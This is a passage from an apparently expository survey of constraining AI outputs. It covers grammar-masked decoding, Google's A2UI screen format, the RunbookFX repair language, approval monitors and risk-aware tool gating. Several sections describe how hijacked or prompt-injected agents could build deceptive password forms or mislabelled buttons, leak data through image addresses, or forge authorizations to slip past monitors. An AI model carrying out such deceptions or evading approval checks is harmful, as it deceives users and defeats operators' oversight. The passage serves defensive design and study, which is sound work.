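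In Dungeon Crawl Infinite, restricting the model to valid tokens can trap it. In one failed script, Qwen was apparently starting a comment with two slashes, but the parser accepted the first as a division sign and rejected the second. On later lines, the model apparently switched to starting comments with two hyphens, and the parser accepted the first as a minus sign. The model kept adding arithmetic to the same expression until it reached the limit. A valid ending always existed, but the model had become very unlikely to generate it.

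Masking can still improve on a single unconstrained attempt. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that it never makes a valid correct answer less likely, provided the prompt and any earlier reasoning stay the same. An answer's constrained probability is its original probability divided by the product of the probabilities left after masking at each step, and that product is at most 1. In the three-digit example, 001 has a probability of 1/8 without constraints. The mask removes half the probability at the last step, so the constrained probability is 1/8 ÷ 1/2 = 1/4, which is still below the 1/3 that discarding and retrying would give.

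### What newer experiments found

Li and colleagues tested models from 2024, and newer results on this kind of decoding are mixed. Mündler et al. (2025) reported in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* that enforcing types in TypeScript, a typed version of JavaScript, more than halved compilation errors and produced more correct programs.

*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) tested the same approach on six models and about 104,000 generated programs. In nearly every comparison, constraints lowered the share of programs that passed their tests. For Qwen2.5-32B at its most predictable setting, the share fell from 82.3% to 72.3% on one set of problems and from 79.5% to 70.1% on another.

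The TypeScript checker was stricter than TypeScript. In one problem, a model began to call a function named `isPalindrome`, which it would have defined further down. TypeScript allows this, but the checker doesn't support it. After the letters "is", the mask steered the model toward `isNaN`, an existing function that tests whether something is not a number, and the resulting program compiled but was wrong. For the smallest model, the checker rejected 982 of 4,231 programs that were written without the mask and that TypeScript accepted. Nguyen and colleagues' proof doesn't apply here, because it requires the mask to allow the correct answer.

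Biagiola and colleagues then measured the effect of small restrictions in TOML, a simple format for configuration files. The table gives the share of files that exactly matched the reference answer:

| Rules enforced | Gemma-2 2B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 40.3% | 62.5% |
| Complete grammar | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| No comments | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
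| No optional spaces | 33.9% | 29.2% | 15.7% |
| No space before an equals sign | 28.6% | 39.7% | 1.9% |

A complete grammar helped the smallest model a lot but gave no benefit to the largest, which rarely made syntax errors. Banning one optional space nearly destroyed the largest model's results, mostly because its generations ran out of time. Banning comments did no harm here, although in sLua it trapped Qwen. Restrictions seem to do harm when they forbid something the model is very likely to write, which is hard to predict from the grammar.

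Li and colleagues say their parser can accept every correct sLua program, so it doesn't have the TypeScript checker's problem. But models learn from ordinary Lua, so the mask may block what they would naturally write wherever sLua differs from it.

Training can reduce the conflict. Biagiola and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-32B for programs that their checker accepted. This raised its constrained score from 72.3% to 77.6%, still below its unconstrained score of 82.0%. *GrammarRL* (2026) describes training with the mask on, so that the model learns from the results of complete constrained answers. Li and colleagues suggested a similar approach as future work.

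Another remedy is to let the model write freely first. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) shows that the distortion at each step grows as the model assigns less probability to valid tokens. An unconstrained draft can raise that probability before masking begins. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on joining the last letters of names, four of six models did better when they reasoned freely and then wrote a constrained answer than when they reasoned inside a JSON field. Qwen3-4B, for instance, scored 60.4% instead of 41.9%. Dungeon Crawl Infinite already has the model describe each talent in words before writing its script, but it constrains that description to JSON.

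The loss of accuracy also varies by model. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that enforcing a grammar lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points for Qwen3-8B, 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B and 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b, though the last figure is noisy. Nguyen and colleagues found no such loss when the prompt and output format stayed the same, and they attribute most reported losses to changes in the prompt or format. Other parts of the set-up can also distort comparisons. An early figure for Qwen in *Inference for Reasoning Models* was far too low because the test had cut off the model's reasoning. Developers would have to measure the effect on the model they plan to use.

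### Explaining the error instead of hiding it

A mask doesn't give the model a reason for a rejection or a chance to revise earlier text. It also requires access to the model's token probabilities, which companies often don't provide for their strongest models. *Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026) presents an alternative for Rust, a programming language with especially strict rules. Several members of the team also worked on the TypeScript method.

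While the model writes, their system repeatedly fills the gaps in the unfinished program with placeholders and sends it to the normal Rust compiler. If the compiler finds an error that no continuation could fix, the system stops the model, shows it the error message and has it start again. In half the cases they analyzed, the system reported the error within three lines of where it originated.

They tested seven models on translating code from C and on using recently changed software libraries. Without feedback, an average of 65.9% of outputs failed to compile. Ordinary feedback, given on finished programs, reduced this to 20.7%, and adding feedback during writing reduced it to 13.1%. For Claude Opus 4.8, compile failures on the library task fell from 51.7% to 6.7% with ordinary feedback and to zero with both kinds. The share of its programs that passed their tests rose from 43.3% to 85.0%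 with ordinary feedback, but only to 86.7% with both.

Dungeon Crawl Infinite could use this approach without weakening its guarantee. The termination proof depends only on what the parser accepts, and the parser can check a script that a closed model wrote freely. Because it can also check an unfinished script, the game could stop the model at the first invalid piece and show it the pattern that should have come next, as the experiment's reflection step already did for finished scripts.

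## A2UI: screens built from a catalogue of approved components

Outside games, some assistants now answer with a screen of buttons and forms instead of a paragraph. A2UI (Agent-to-User Interface) is Google's open format for describing such screens as data. An agent sends a description of the screen, and the receiving application draws it with its own components. Version 1.0, the current specification, became the first stable release on November 11, 2026. *A2UI 1.0* (Motwani, 2026) lists Atlassian and Bloomberg among the companies building with the format.

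Google's *Introducing A2UI* (2025) gives the example of booking a restaurant table by chat. The user suggests 7 p.m., learns that it is full, and has to ask which times are free. A form with a date picker and a button would be quicker. But the agent that designs the form may run on another company's server, so the form could be deceptive or simply badly made.

The model inside the agent is the proposer, and the engine is the *renderer*, the part of the application that draws the screen. A *catalogue* lists the components and functions the agent may use.

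### A booking form, from catalogue to click

According to A2UI's *Catalogs*, the project's basic catalogue has 18 components, such as columns, text, images, buttons and sliders, and 14 functions for jobs such as checking input, formatting dates and opening web pages. The renderer sends the agent a list of the catalogues it supports, and the agent picks one. The agent's software puts the chosen catalogue in the model's prompt and checks the reply against its schemas. If the check fails, the model can try again with an error message that identifies the faulty field.

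This invented form follows A2UI's *v1.0 Protocol Specification* (2025). It omits the labels for the two inputs, and "restaurant_v1" stands for a catalogue that includes the basic components:

```
{"version": "1.0", "createSurface": {
  "surfaceId": "booking_1",
  "catalogId": "restaurant_v1",
  "dataModel": {"booking": {"time": "", "guests": 2}},
  "components": [
    {"id": "root", "component": "Column",
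     "children": ["title", "time", "guests", "confirm"]},
    {"id": "title", "component": "Text", "text": "Book a table"},
    {"id": "time", "component": "DateTimeInput",
     "enableDate": true, "enableTime": true,
     "value": {"@path": "/booking/time"}},
    {"id": "guests", "component": "Slider", "min": 1, "max": 8,
     "value": {"@path": "/booking/guests"}},
    {"id": "confirm", "component": "Button", "child": "confirm_text",
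     "action": {"event": {"name": "confirm_booking", "context": {
       "time": {"@path": "/booking/time"},
       "guests": {"@path": "/booking/guests"}}}},
     "@checks": [{"condition": {"@call": "required",
       "args": {"value": {"@path": "/booking/time"}}},
       "message": "Choose a time."}]},
    {"id": "confirm_text", "component": "Text", "text": "Confirm"}
  ]}}
```

The components form a flat list, and each container lists its children by identifier. The column called "root" contains the title, the two inputs and the button, and the button contains its label. A model can write the list in any order, and the renderer can start drawing before the whole list arrives, using placeholders for missing parts.

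The *data model* holds the values that the components display or change. When the user drags the slider to 4, the renderer immediately changes the stored number of guests from 2 to 4 on the user's device. The button's check requires a time, so the renderer keeps the button disabled until the user has chosen one. When the user clicks, the renderer looks up the two values and sends this message:

```
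{"version": "1.0", "action": {
  "name": "confirm_booking",
  "surfaceId": "booking_1",
  "sourceComponentId": "confirm",
  "timestamp": "2026-12-05T10:15:00Z",
  "context": {"time": "2026-12-11T19:00:00Z", "guests": 4}}}
```

The agent can then book the table and send new components that replace the form with a confirmation.

### Why the agent can't supply a script

The form contains no executable code. The renderer finds the word "Button" in the catalogue and runs the button code that the application's developers wrote. It does the same for "required". The renderer can't draw a component type that is missing from the catalogue, because it has no code for it.

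This keeps out script only if the renderer also handles the values safely. A web address that begins with "javascript:" can make a browser run the rest of the address as code. A2UI's *v1.0 Basic Catalog Guide* requires the function that opens links to accept only ordinary web addresses and to run only when the user clicks. Images and other media have their own list of permitted address types. Browsers ignore tabs and line breaks in an address, so the renderer has to ignore them too when it checks a media address. Otherwise, an address with a tab in the middle of "javascript" would pass the check.

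Agents can also supply patterns for checking input, such as ten digits for a phone number. Some patterns, such as `(a+)+$`, can take about twice as long to check with each extra character of input and freeze the application. The specification requires renderers to reject such patterns before running them. Dungeon Crawl Infinite solved a larger version of this problem by capping loops.

Renderers also need a limit on the number of components on a screen. A list can repeat a component for every item in the data model, and that component can contain another list that reads the same data. With 1,000 items, two nested lists would require a million components, much as counts multiply in Latent Space.

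Custom components can undo the protection. Developers can register almost any component, including an *iframe*, which displays one web page inside another. According to A2UI's project page, this puts "security firmly in the developer's hands". If an approved component inserts the agent's text into the page as HTML, the agent could include a script in that text.

### Valid forms that mislead

Suppose an attacker controls the restaurant's agent. The attacker adds a line of text, "Your session has expired. Sign in to keep your table", and a text field in the "obscured" style, which is the basic catalogue's standard password field. Every component is valid, and the renderer draws them all in the application's fonts and colors. This native look, which Google presents as an advantage, does benefit legitimate screens, but it also removes a visual clue that the request comes from someone else. The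 application could restore that clue by drawing a frame with the agent's verified name around each agent's screen, outside the area the agent controls.

Accessibility labels allow a less visible deception. The agent can give a button separate text for screen readers, and the specification requires this text to override the visible label. A button could therefore show "Cancel" while a blind user hears "Continue". A reviewer who only looked at the screen would miss this.

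Images can leak information without a click, because the renderer fetches them from an address that the agent supplies. An agent hijacked by prompt injection could put a customer's phone number in the address of an image on the attacker's server, and the renderer would send the number there when it fetched the image. Accepting images only from approved servers would prevent this.

Text can also leave the device before the user submits it. According to the specification, typing sends nothing to the agent until the user takes an action such as clicking a button. But if a check calls a function that the renderer doesn't have, the renderer may forward the call to the agent along with the current values. This is useful for checking whether a table is free, but it also appears to let an agent attach such a check to a text field and receive the field's contents before the user clicks anything. Renderers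 can prevent this by accepting only functions declared in the catalogue, provided that developers review what each one receives.

In *AegisUI*, Uddin and Hajira (2026) tested whether software could detect misleading screens that pass a schema check. They generated 3,000 harmless screen descriptions and altered copies of others to make 1,000 malicious ones. The attacks included adding password fields, connecting a display to private data and putting a harmless label on a button that deletes an account. The descriptions resemble A2UI but use ten component types of their own.

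The best detector, trained on labeled attacks, caught 148 of 200 malicious screens and wrongly flagged 3 of 600 harmless ones. It caught every screen stuffed with extra components, though a simple size limit might have caught those too. Swapped button labels were the hardest attack to detect. The detector divided the number of mismatched buttons by the number of components, so one bad button among 20 components scored only 0.05.

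A false alarm rate of 0.5% is less reassuring when attacks are rare. If 100 of every 100,000 screens were malicious, this detector would catch about 74 of them and raise about 500 false alarms. It would probably do worse against real attackers, who could avoid the words it looks for, as Uddin and Hajira acknowledge.

### What happens after the click

The agent chooses the string "confirm_booking" as the action name, and the catalogue has no entry for it. The action has no effect on the restaurant until code on the agent's side acts on it, so that code needs its own fixed vocabulary. The code should reject names outside that vocabulary and check that the user is allowed to book, that the table is free and that the number of guests is valid. Without the last check, someone might book a table for 2.5 people, because the basic catalogue's slider allows decimals.

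The form's own checks can't do this job. The agent writes them, as the model in Story2Game writes most of an action's preconditions, and they run on the user's device. A modified application could send the same message without showing the form.

A misleading label matters most when software treats the click as permission. If the account system requires a click before it deletes anything, an agent could get that click by labelling the delete button "View invoice". An agent that can already delete the account without a click has no need to trick the user. For important actions, the application could write a confirmation such as "Delete your account?" itself, based on the actual operation, so that the agent doesn't control the wording.

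The agent can also supply a description of the click, such as "Submitted order #123", which the renderer includes in its message. An application that stored this description as proof of consent would be storing the agent's account of what the user agreed to.

If a language model reads the returned message, the user's text could carry a prompt injection. In its security guidance for AG-UI, a protocol that can carry A2UI messages, Microsoft warns that values in an application's state can alter a model's behavior just as messages can. Motwani writes that with A2UI "sensitive values never reach the model". That can be true of data that ordinary code fills in after the model has designed the screen, but not of what the user types if the agent passes it to the model.

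### Larger and smaller catalogues

Most developers of finished products will want their own catalogue. The project's documentation gives the example of a flight card with a required flight number, an optional fare and a list of buttons. The agent may place the card only inside a column or a list. Google's experimental maps catalogue adds maps and place details. Google Cloud offers a richer set of components in Gemini Enterprise, its product for building company agents.

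Catalogues can add functions as well as components. In the documentation's travel catalogue, one function saves a boarding pass to the user's device, and the agent can call it without the user clicking anything. The catalogue specifies who may call each function, and by default the agent may not. A developer who gave the agent access to a function that deletes saved passes would let it delete them without confirmation, even though every message remained valid. Since version 1.0, one screen can mix several catalogues, so developers need to consider together everything the renderer supports.

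A smaller catalogue can remove some risks. For example, a restaurant could offer only a date picker, a guest selector and a button with fixed text, so users would have no text field in which to type a password. Google's software for agents can also switch catalogues to match a user's permissions.

Angular Architects' *A2UI with a DSL* describes a dashboard in which the model writes in a narrower language on top of A2UI. The model can't choose whether flights appear in a table or a list, because the language has no option for it. Angular Architects consider the gains in speed, cost and control worth this loss for most business software.

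### Widgets, composed screens and generated code

A2UI's website places composed screens between ready-made widgets and generated code. The three options give the model different amounts of freedom, much as Roblox's car template, Latent Space and GROMIT do in games. For a restaurant booking, they might work like this:

| Approach | What the model supplies | Possible result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
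| Pre-built widget | The restaurant and suggested times | The same booking form for everyone | Can't adapt to an unusual request |
| Composed screen | Components, their arrangement and text | A form with an added question about allergies | Can't create a new kind of component |
| Generated code | The whole interface, including its behavior | A floor plan where the user drags guests between tables | Needs a sandbox, and nobody has reviewed the code |

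Google argues for composed screens mainly because they can adapt to the conversation without running code from the agent. They also match the application's design, and the same description works on phones and on the web. Another program can read the list of components much more easily than it could work out what a page of code will do, which helps when one agent coordinates several others.

A *sandbox* instead protects the application by running the generated code in an isolated area, where the browser can block it from reading the surrounding page or contacting other servers. The code can draw anything, including the floor plan, but it can affect the application only through messages that the application accepts. In effect, the fixed vocabulary limits these messages instead of what appears on the screen. This makes a strong case for generated code when the interface is new, as in a simulation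 or an unusual chart.

But a sandbox can't prevent deceptive screens. Generated code can draw a password field as easily as an A2UI agent can request one, and it could send the password out in any message the sandbox permits. Sandboxed pages also tend to look different from the surrounding application. Google counts this as a drawback, but it may help users notice that the content comes from elsewhere.

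MCP Apps, a standard for showing interfaces inside AI assistants, typically displays pre-built pages in sandboxed iframes. A2UI's web renderer can run inside such a page, which limits the damage if the renderer has a bug. For a routine task such as booking a table, a screen composed from the catalogue seems the better default, with sandboxed code reserved for requests that the catalogue can't meet.

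### Measurements of generated interfaces

Current models rarely break A2UI's format. Very Good Ventures' *GenUI Model Benchmarks* tested 31 combinations of models and settings and counted replies with invented components, schema errors or no usable screen. Thirty combinations had no such failures. The other, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning turned on, failed in 40% of replies. Each result comes from only 15 replies (three turns of conversation repeated five times), so a model that failed 18% of the time would still have about a one-in-20 chance of a perfect score. Average response times ranged from 1.7 to 17 seconds. Very Good Ventures notes that the benchmark can't measure whether an interface is good for the person using it.

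Other research has the same gap. *Beyond a Single Judge* (2026) reports that most evaluations of generated interfaces still measure whether the interfaces work or how good their code is, which leaves open whether users can trust, control and understand them.

*Design Theater* (2026) compares the design reasoning that interface-generating tools show users with the interfaces they build. Roughly 25% of that reasoning did not appear in the finished interface, and the figure rose to 34% for functional requirements. An agent using A2UI could likewise tell users they can edit their booking but leave out the button, and the schema would still accept the result.

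The most detailed evidence on deception concerns generated web code. In *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) had four models write 1,080 parts of online shops, such as shopping carts and membership forms. Four interaction designers examined the parts and found at least one deceptive design in 55.8% of them. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-V3, all more than a year old, so the rate may differ for current models.

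No attacker was involved, and a third of the prompts did not mention anyone's interests. Compared with these neutral prompts, prompts to maximize sales or similar business measures raised the share by 15.8 percentage points, while prompts asking for usable design lowered it by only 5.8 points. Since the three groups were equal in size, these changes imply rates of about 68% for business prompts, 52% for neutral ones and 47% for user-centered ones. In a second study of 216 components, instructions based on human values reduced deception more than explicit instructions to avoid it.

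A catalogue would block some of these designs. One generated membership form had no close button, so shoppers had to join. A2UI's basic catalogue requires renderers to provide a way to close every dialog window. Many of the other designs used color to influence choices, and version 1.0 does not let an agent set an application's brand colors. The agent can still make "Join" a prominent button and "No thanks" a plain link, or put a fee in small, pale caption text.

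Omissions are harder to prevent. Chen and colleagues found shopping carts with no way to remove an item. In A2UI, such a cart could consist entirely of valid components, because the general schema doesn't require a cart to have a remove button. The application's developers could provide a complete cart as a single component with the button built in, but then the model couldn't design its own.

None of these studies tested A2UI's safety. Very Good Ventures measured only valid output and speed, Uddin and Hajira used synthetic screens in a similar format, and Chen and colleagues studied unrestricted HTML and CSS. A direct test would compare shops that models built with and without a catalogue, measuring how often people misunderstood what they were agreeing to in each version.

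## RunbookFX: repair actions limited by risk, permission and reversibility

Companies that run cloud services keep *runbooks*, written procedures for diagnosing and repairing failures, and some now have language models suggest or carry out the repairs. Restarting the wrong server can turn a small fault into an outage. A list of permitted actions is a weak contract for this work because the same restart may fix one failure and worsen another. The contract should also cover how dangerous an action is, who has allowed it and whether anyone can undo it.

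*RunbookFX* describes a typed domain-specific language that covers risk, permission and reversibility. Yifan Xiao, Shijie Li and Yuhao Ge presented it at ICFP, a functional programming conference, in August 2026. A language model writes programs with operations such as `observe`, which reads the state of the system, `act`, which changes it, and `rollback`, which undoes a change. A verifier then filters the programs.

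### Three parts to an effect

In RunbookFX, an effect has three parts:

- the severity of the risk
- the capabilities the program uses, meaning its permissions for particular kinds of action
- a whole number for the resources available to undo changes

Xiao and colleagues add four axioms that link an action's risk, permission and reversibility, which lets them prove safety properties that a plain list of effects can't express. For example, a rule could require every risky action to have a way to undo it.

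In an invented example of how such a check could work, an online shop's checkout page starts failing after someone changes its settings. The engine's designers have graded four operations. A restore point is a saved copy that the engine can return to.

| Operation | Risk | Permission needed | Restore points needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| observe error_rate | None | Read checkout measurements | 0 |
| act set_config | Medium | Change checkout settings | 1 |
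| act shift_traffic | Medium | Redirect checkout traffic | 1 |
| rollback set_config | Medium | Change checkout settings | 0 (uses the one already set aside) |

For this incident, the operators allow risk up to medium, all three permissions and one restore point. The model proposes this program:

```
errors = observe error_rate of checkout
if errors > 5%:
    act set_config of checkout to version_41
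    errors = observe error_rate of checkout
    if errors > 5%:
        rollback set_config
```

The type checker takes the highest risk of any line, collects the permissions and adds up the restore points. The result is medium risk, two permissions and one restore point, so the program passes.

Now suppose the model replaces the last line with `act shift_traffic of checkout to backup_servers`. The program then needs two restore points, and the checker rejects it. Every action is in the vocabulary, has an acceptable risk and the operators' permission, but the second change could not be undone. The new line runs only if the first repair fails, so a test in which that repair worked would never reach it, but the type checker still examines it.

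The check gives little protection if the model can set the grades. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026), a proposal for limiting the total risk that a group of agents can take, has the runtime classify each effect. A hijacked agent can still propose a non-refundable payment, but it can't label the payment refundable. If the runtime doesn't recognize an effect, it applies whichever matching class uses the most of the risk budget. Latent Space doesn't protect its mana costs in this way.

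### Type checking and replay

RunbookFX's verifier works in the style of *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis* (CEGIS), in which a generator proposes candidates and a verifier rejects bad ones with a counterexample that guides the next attempt. The RunbookFX verifier filters candidates by checking their types without running anything and by replaying them against contracts without touching the live system.

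A *handler* is the code that carries out each operation, and a replay replaces the live handler with a substitute. In the shop example, the substitute could return measurements recorded during the incident when the program calls `observe`. Suppose a contract allows a program to redirect traffic only to healthy servers. A program whose only action is to send traffic to the backup servers would pass the type check, because it needs one restore point and a permission it has. It would fail the replay if the backup servers were down in the recording.

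A recording is less helpful after the first repair, because its later error rates come from a system that nobody repaired in that way. They can't show whether the new settings would have worked.

Xiao and colleagues show that guarantees established with the replay handler also hold for any live handler that is *bisimilar* to it, meaning that each can match the other's behavior step by step. Real systems may not meet this condition, for example if an engineer changes the settings between the program's observation and its action.

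Using a language model as the generator also weakens the loop. *AutoCedar* (2026), which uses the same method to write access-control policies, points out that a conventional generator can remove each earlier counterexample from its search, whereas a language model may repeat a mistake the verifier has already shown it. This takes extra time but doesn't reduce safety, because a candidate still has to pass the full check to be accepted.

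### What remains unproved

Xiao and colleagues wrote about 2,200 lines of proof in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The finished part covers the rules for combining effects and four safety theorems. One theorem, Progress, is the standard guarantee that a well-typed program doesn't get stuck partway. Another states that no single step can take an unauthorized action. A third concerns the preservation of well-formed effects. The fourth, Rollback Linearity, concerns rollback resources; in type theory, a "linear" resource is one that code must use exactly once.

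The proof also has 27 supporting obligations about substitution and runs of several steps, of which 18 are complete and nine remain open. All nine trace back to one substitution lemma, which says that replacing a variable with a value of the same type leaves a program well typed. For example, a repair program that type-checks with a variable for the service should still type-check when "checkout" replaces that variable.

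This lemma is a standard result for typed languages, so the gap probably doesn't hide a flaw. *λ_A* (2026) includes a complete machine-checked proof of a substitution lemma for a language that combines agents, though its types don't yet track effects. But the guarantee for a whole run won't be fully machine-checked until someone proves the nine obligations. The induction from safe steps to safe sequences works only if each step leaves the program in a condition that the single-step theorem covers.

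### What the results measure

Xiao and colleagues tested RunbookFX's diagnoses on the *RCAEval* benchmark (Pham, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which has 735 failure cases from three systems built of *microservices*, small programs that call one another. RunbookFX's first guess at the cause was right 64% of the time, compared with 53% for the best language-model baseline.

On ITBench, a separate benchmark used to test repairs, RunbookFX succeeded in 38% of cases. That is 3.3 times the rate of the benchmark's official agent, which implies about 11.5% for that agent. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the type system, because the two agents may also differ in their models, prompts and tools. A fairer test would give one model the same tools with and without the types.

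Other agents have done better on other benchmarks. In *SREGym* (2026), repair success ranged from 40.4% to 78.5%, depending on the agent and model. In *Incident-Arena* (2026), the best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 65% of the work on 20 tasks written by people. The tasks differ too much to rank the agents, but 38% is not a high rate for a repair agent. Undoing changes may improve repair rates, since *SREGym* attributes the highest rate in its tests to an agent that undoes a failed repair and tries again.

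RunbookFX also had no safety violations, and every program had full rollback coverage. Xiao and colleagues say these results hold "by construction", so they follow from the definitions. If a violation is an action outside the program's permitted effects, and the engine never runs a program containing one, the count will be zero with any model and any number of tests. A program can still cause an outage without committing a violation, for example by restoring the wrong version of the checkout settings. Full coverage means that the resources for a rollback exist, but the rollback could still fail.

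Evidence from real operations is scarcer. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of automated incident response, concludes that repair scripts written by language models have been shown to work but not to be safe in production. It names Narya, a system that predicts failures and makes limited preventive repairs, as the strongest comparison because Narya has fifteen months of production results.

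### Measuring the damage from permitted actions

A better measure of safety is how often a repair harms something that was working. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this for *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*. They caused five kinds of fault in a test version of a social network, 100 times each, and compared four ways of choosing repairs:

| Method | Faults repaired | Healthy services harmed | Successful rollbacks | Actions sent to a person |
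|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes and runs any repair | 64.0% | 25.6% | 55% | 0% |
| Fixed repair for each fault | 66.0% | 19.8% | 62% | 0% |
| Model picks from five typed actions | 78.0% | 14.2% | 70% | 0% |
| Typed actions with simulation and a gate | 87.4% | 5.2% | 90% | 35% |

The same model produced the repairs in the first and third rows, so comparing them gives fairly direct evidence for a fixed vocabulary. Limiting the model to restarts, traffic changes and three other actions nearly halved the damage and increased the number of faults repaired. But legal actions still harmed 14.2% of the healthy services, and three in ten rollbacks failed.

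The complete system, GuardedAct, first tries each action on a simulated copy of the network. It then scores the action as

1 − (*B* / *B*max) × (1 − *r*).

*B* is the simulated damage to services within three links of the target, weighted by their traffic. *B*max is the largest *B* among the candidates for that incident. The last term, *r*, is a fixed grade for how easily an operator can reverse each type of action, from 0.90 for a configuration rollback to 0.10 for a restart. Actions that score at least 0.6 run automatically, and the rest go to a person.

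Dividing by *B*max makes the score depend on what else the model proposes. If a restart is the only candidate, it scores 0.10 and goes to a person, even if it would do very little damage. If the model also proposes draining a server, which would do 2.5 times as much damage, the same restart scores 1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.64 and runs automatically. An absolute limit on damage would avoid this.

As Cai and colleagues raised the gate's threshold from 0.3 to 0.9, harm fell from 12% to under 2%, but the share of faults repaired also fell, from 94% to 65%, and the share of actions people had to review rose from 5% to 80%. Removing the gate altogether also lowered the repair rate, by 14 to 20 points. Both findings can be true if the actions that score below 0.3 cause most of the secondary failures.

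Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, use reversibility to decide which actions need review. Their runtime for software agents, built at Amazon, lets an agent edit files without asking, because the runtime keeps the earlier contents and can restore them. Irreversible actions, such as certain web requests, also skip review if a permission has limited their reach in advance. The agent discusses any other action with a second model that has no tools, and they may find a way to do the work that needs no review. If they don't, a person reads a description of the action's effect, instead of the raw command, and decides whether to allow it.

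### Approvals that expire

A person's approval can be out of date by the time an agent acts on it. The engineer who approved a repair may have seen different diagnostics, and the saved copy may predate other changes. A compiler can check some conditions on the order and timing of actions in advance. *ETAS* (2026), a language for agent systems, has specifications for which operations a program may request and in what order. But whether an approval is still current depends on what happens during the run.

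*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) tests a monitor for an incident-response agent. The monitor allows a repair only if an approval finished no more than six steps ago and a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the state, finished no more than three steps ago. Each attempted action counts as one step, and each successful completion counts as another.

Suppose the agent gets approval at step 2, runs a diagnostic in steps 3 and 4, and makes a checkpoint in steps 5 and 6. It requests the repair at step 7, five steps after the approval, and the monitor allows it. If the agent ran one more diagnostic before requesting the repair, the approval would be seven steps old and the monitor would block the repair.

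The approval counts only when trusted code has validated it. If the model merely writes that an engineer approved the repair, nothing changes.

A second monitor checks the agent's outgoing reports for a secret key and an unapproved destination. Ferrando ran seven scripted sequences with 34 decisions, 28 of them safe and six unsafe. With no monitor, all six unsafe actions went through. With either monitor alone, two did. Both monitors together stopped all six and blocked none of the safe ones. These tests show that the monitors enforce their rules on chosen cases, but they don't measure how often a real agent would break those rules. A small language model also drove the agent, but only in four single runs.

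Ferrando's monitor checks each request separately, so after a refusal the agent can obtain approval and try again. If the rule were "the agent never requests an unapproved repair", one unapproved request would count as a permanent violation, and a monitor that blocked all violations would then block every later repair.

Small choices about which information the monitor receives can undo the protection. If it ignored diagnostics, an agent could run any number of them without the approval aging. Because age is counted in steps, an approval also stays fresh while the agent sits idle overnight, so a limit in hours would need timestamps. In another test, the monitor had to match each approval to its own incident. When Ferrando removed the incident labels, the monitor allowed a report about one incident based on an approval for another.

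Ferrando proves by induction that no unsafe action takes effect, as in the proof about health in the game with the flask of cold fire. The proof requires every action to pass through the monitor, one at a time, and the system to block the action if the monitor fails. If the monitor checked two requests at once, it could approve both based on a state that one of them is about to change.

### Hiding an action until someone authorizes it

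Ferrando's monitor blocks a dangerous request after the model makes it. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) instead removes the action from the model's list of tools until someone authorizes it. The paper calls this method *risk-aware causal gating* and tests it on an office assistant that handles email, files and calendars.

Each tool has a contract that lists the facts it requires, the facts it produces, its risk and any authorization it needs. The gate finds the most efficient sequence of tools that leads to the user's goal and shows the model only the next tool or tools in that sequence. If one of those is risky and its authorization is missing, the gate hides it and shows a tool that can establish the authorization. If no trusted tool can do that, the agent must stop and ask for outside help.

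For the request "Reply to Dana's budget email and send it", the model searches for the email, reads it, drafts a reply and sends it. The sending tool stays hidden from the model until the state includes "recipient confirmed". If the user only wants a summary, the sending tool never appears, so an instruction planted in the email can't trigger it. This works only if the software rejects calls to hidden tools, since a model could guess a tool's name.

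Risk also affects which sequence the gate chooses. A low-risk tool adds no penalty, a medium-risk tool adds 1 and a high-risk tool adds 4. The gate multiplies the penalty by an adjustable weight, adds the number of steps and picks the sequence with the lowest total. With a weight of 0.5, a one-step shortcut through a high-risk tool scores 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, while a safe four-step route scores 4. The gate would pick the shortcut and then hide its unauthorized tool, leaving the agent unable to continue. With the default weight of 2, the shortcut scores 9, so the gate picks the safe route. In the experiment, the lower weight let no attacks through but caused half of the tasks that needed authorization to fail.

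Iyer and Suresh Babu built a benchmark with 100 tools and 182 tasks. They added three versions of a prompt injection to each of 80 tasks, giving 240 attacks. A simple program acted as the agent and followed an injected instruction whenever the required tool was visible to it, which is the worst case for a defense.

| Tools the agent could see | Average risky tools visible per step | Successful attacks |
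|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 26.00 | 100% |
| Ten best keyword matches | 2.66 | 100% |
| All that could run at that moment | 1.51 | 75% |
| Next on the shortest route | 0.20 | 25% |
| Risk-aware gating, default weight | 0.18 | 0% |

The agent completed every ordinary task under all five methods. Most of the reduction in attacks came from showing only the next tool on the route, and the risk and authorization rules stopped the remaining attacks.

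Seven language models, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-OSS 120B, then replaced the simple program. Each made the dangerous call in 25% of attacks with the shortest-route method and in none with gating. These identical figures reflect the test's design more than the models' behavior. A quarter of the 80 tasks deliberately included a dangerous shortcut, and the test forced most models to choose a tool at every step, so a model offered only the dangerous one could not decline. Gating used about 17% more tokens than the shortest-route method, partly because of the extra authorization steps.

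The guarantee fails if text from an attacker can create an authorization. When Iyer and Suresh Babu let the injected text write the missing fact into the state, the success rate of attacks rose from zero to 25%, the same as without the risk and authorization rules. A repair agent would face this danger if the tool that reads error logs could also set "repair approved", because logs can contain text that outsiders sent.

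Even without forgery, an authorization may be set without the approval its name implies. In the benchmark, reading an email is enough to set "deletion approved" for it. An attacker who gets the assistant to read a message therefore meets that condition, and the deletion tool stays hidden only because deleting isn't a step toward the user's goal. The gate also doesn't check how the model uses a tool after authorization, so an injection could still change the text of a reply that the user wanted to send. Reviewers can find weak authorizations without running the agent by listing the tools that can set each one and checking what those tools confirm.

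## ELBA and TACIT: agent programs whose types limit their effects

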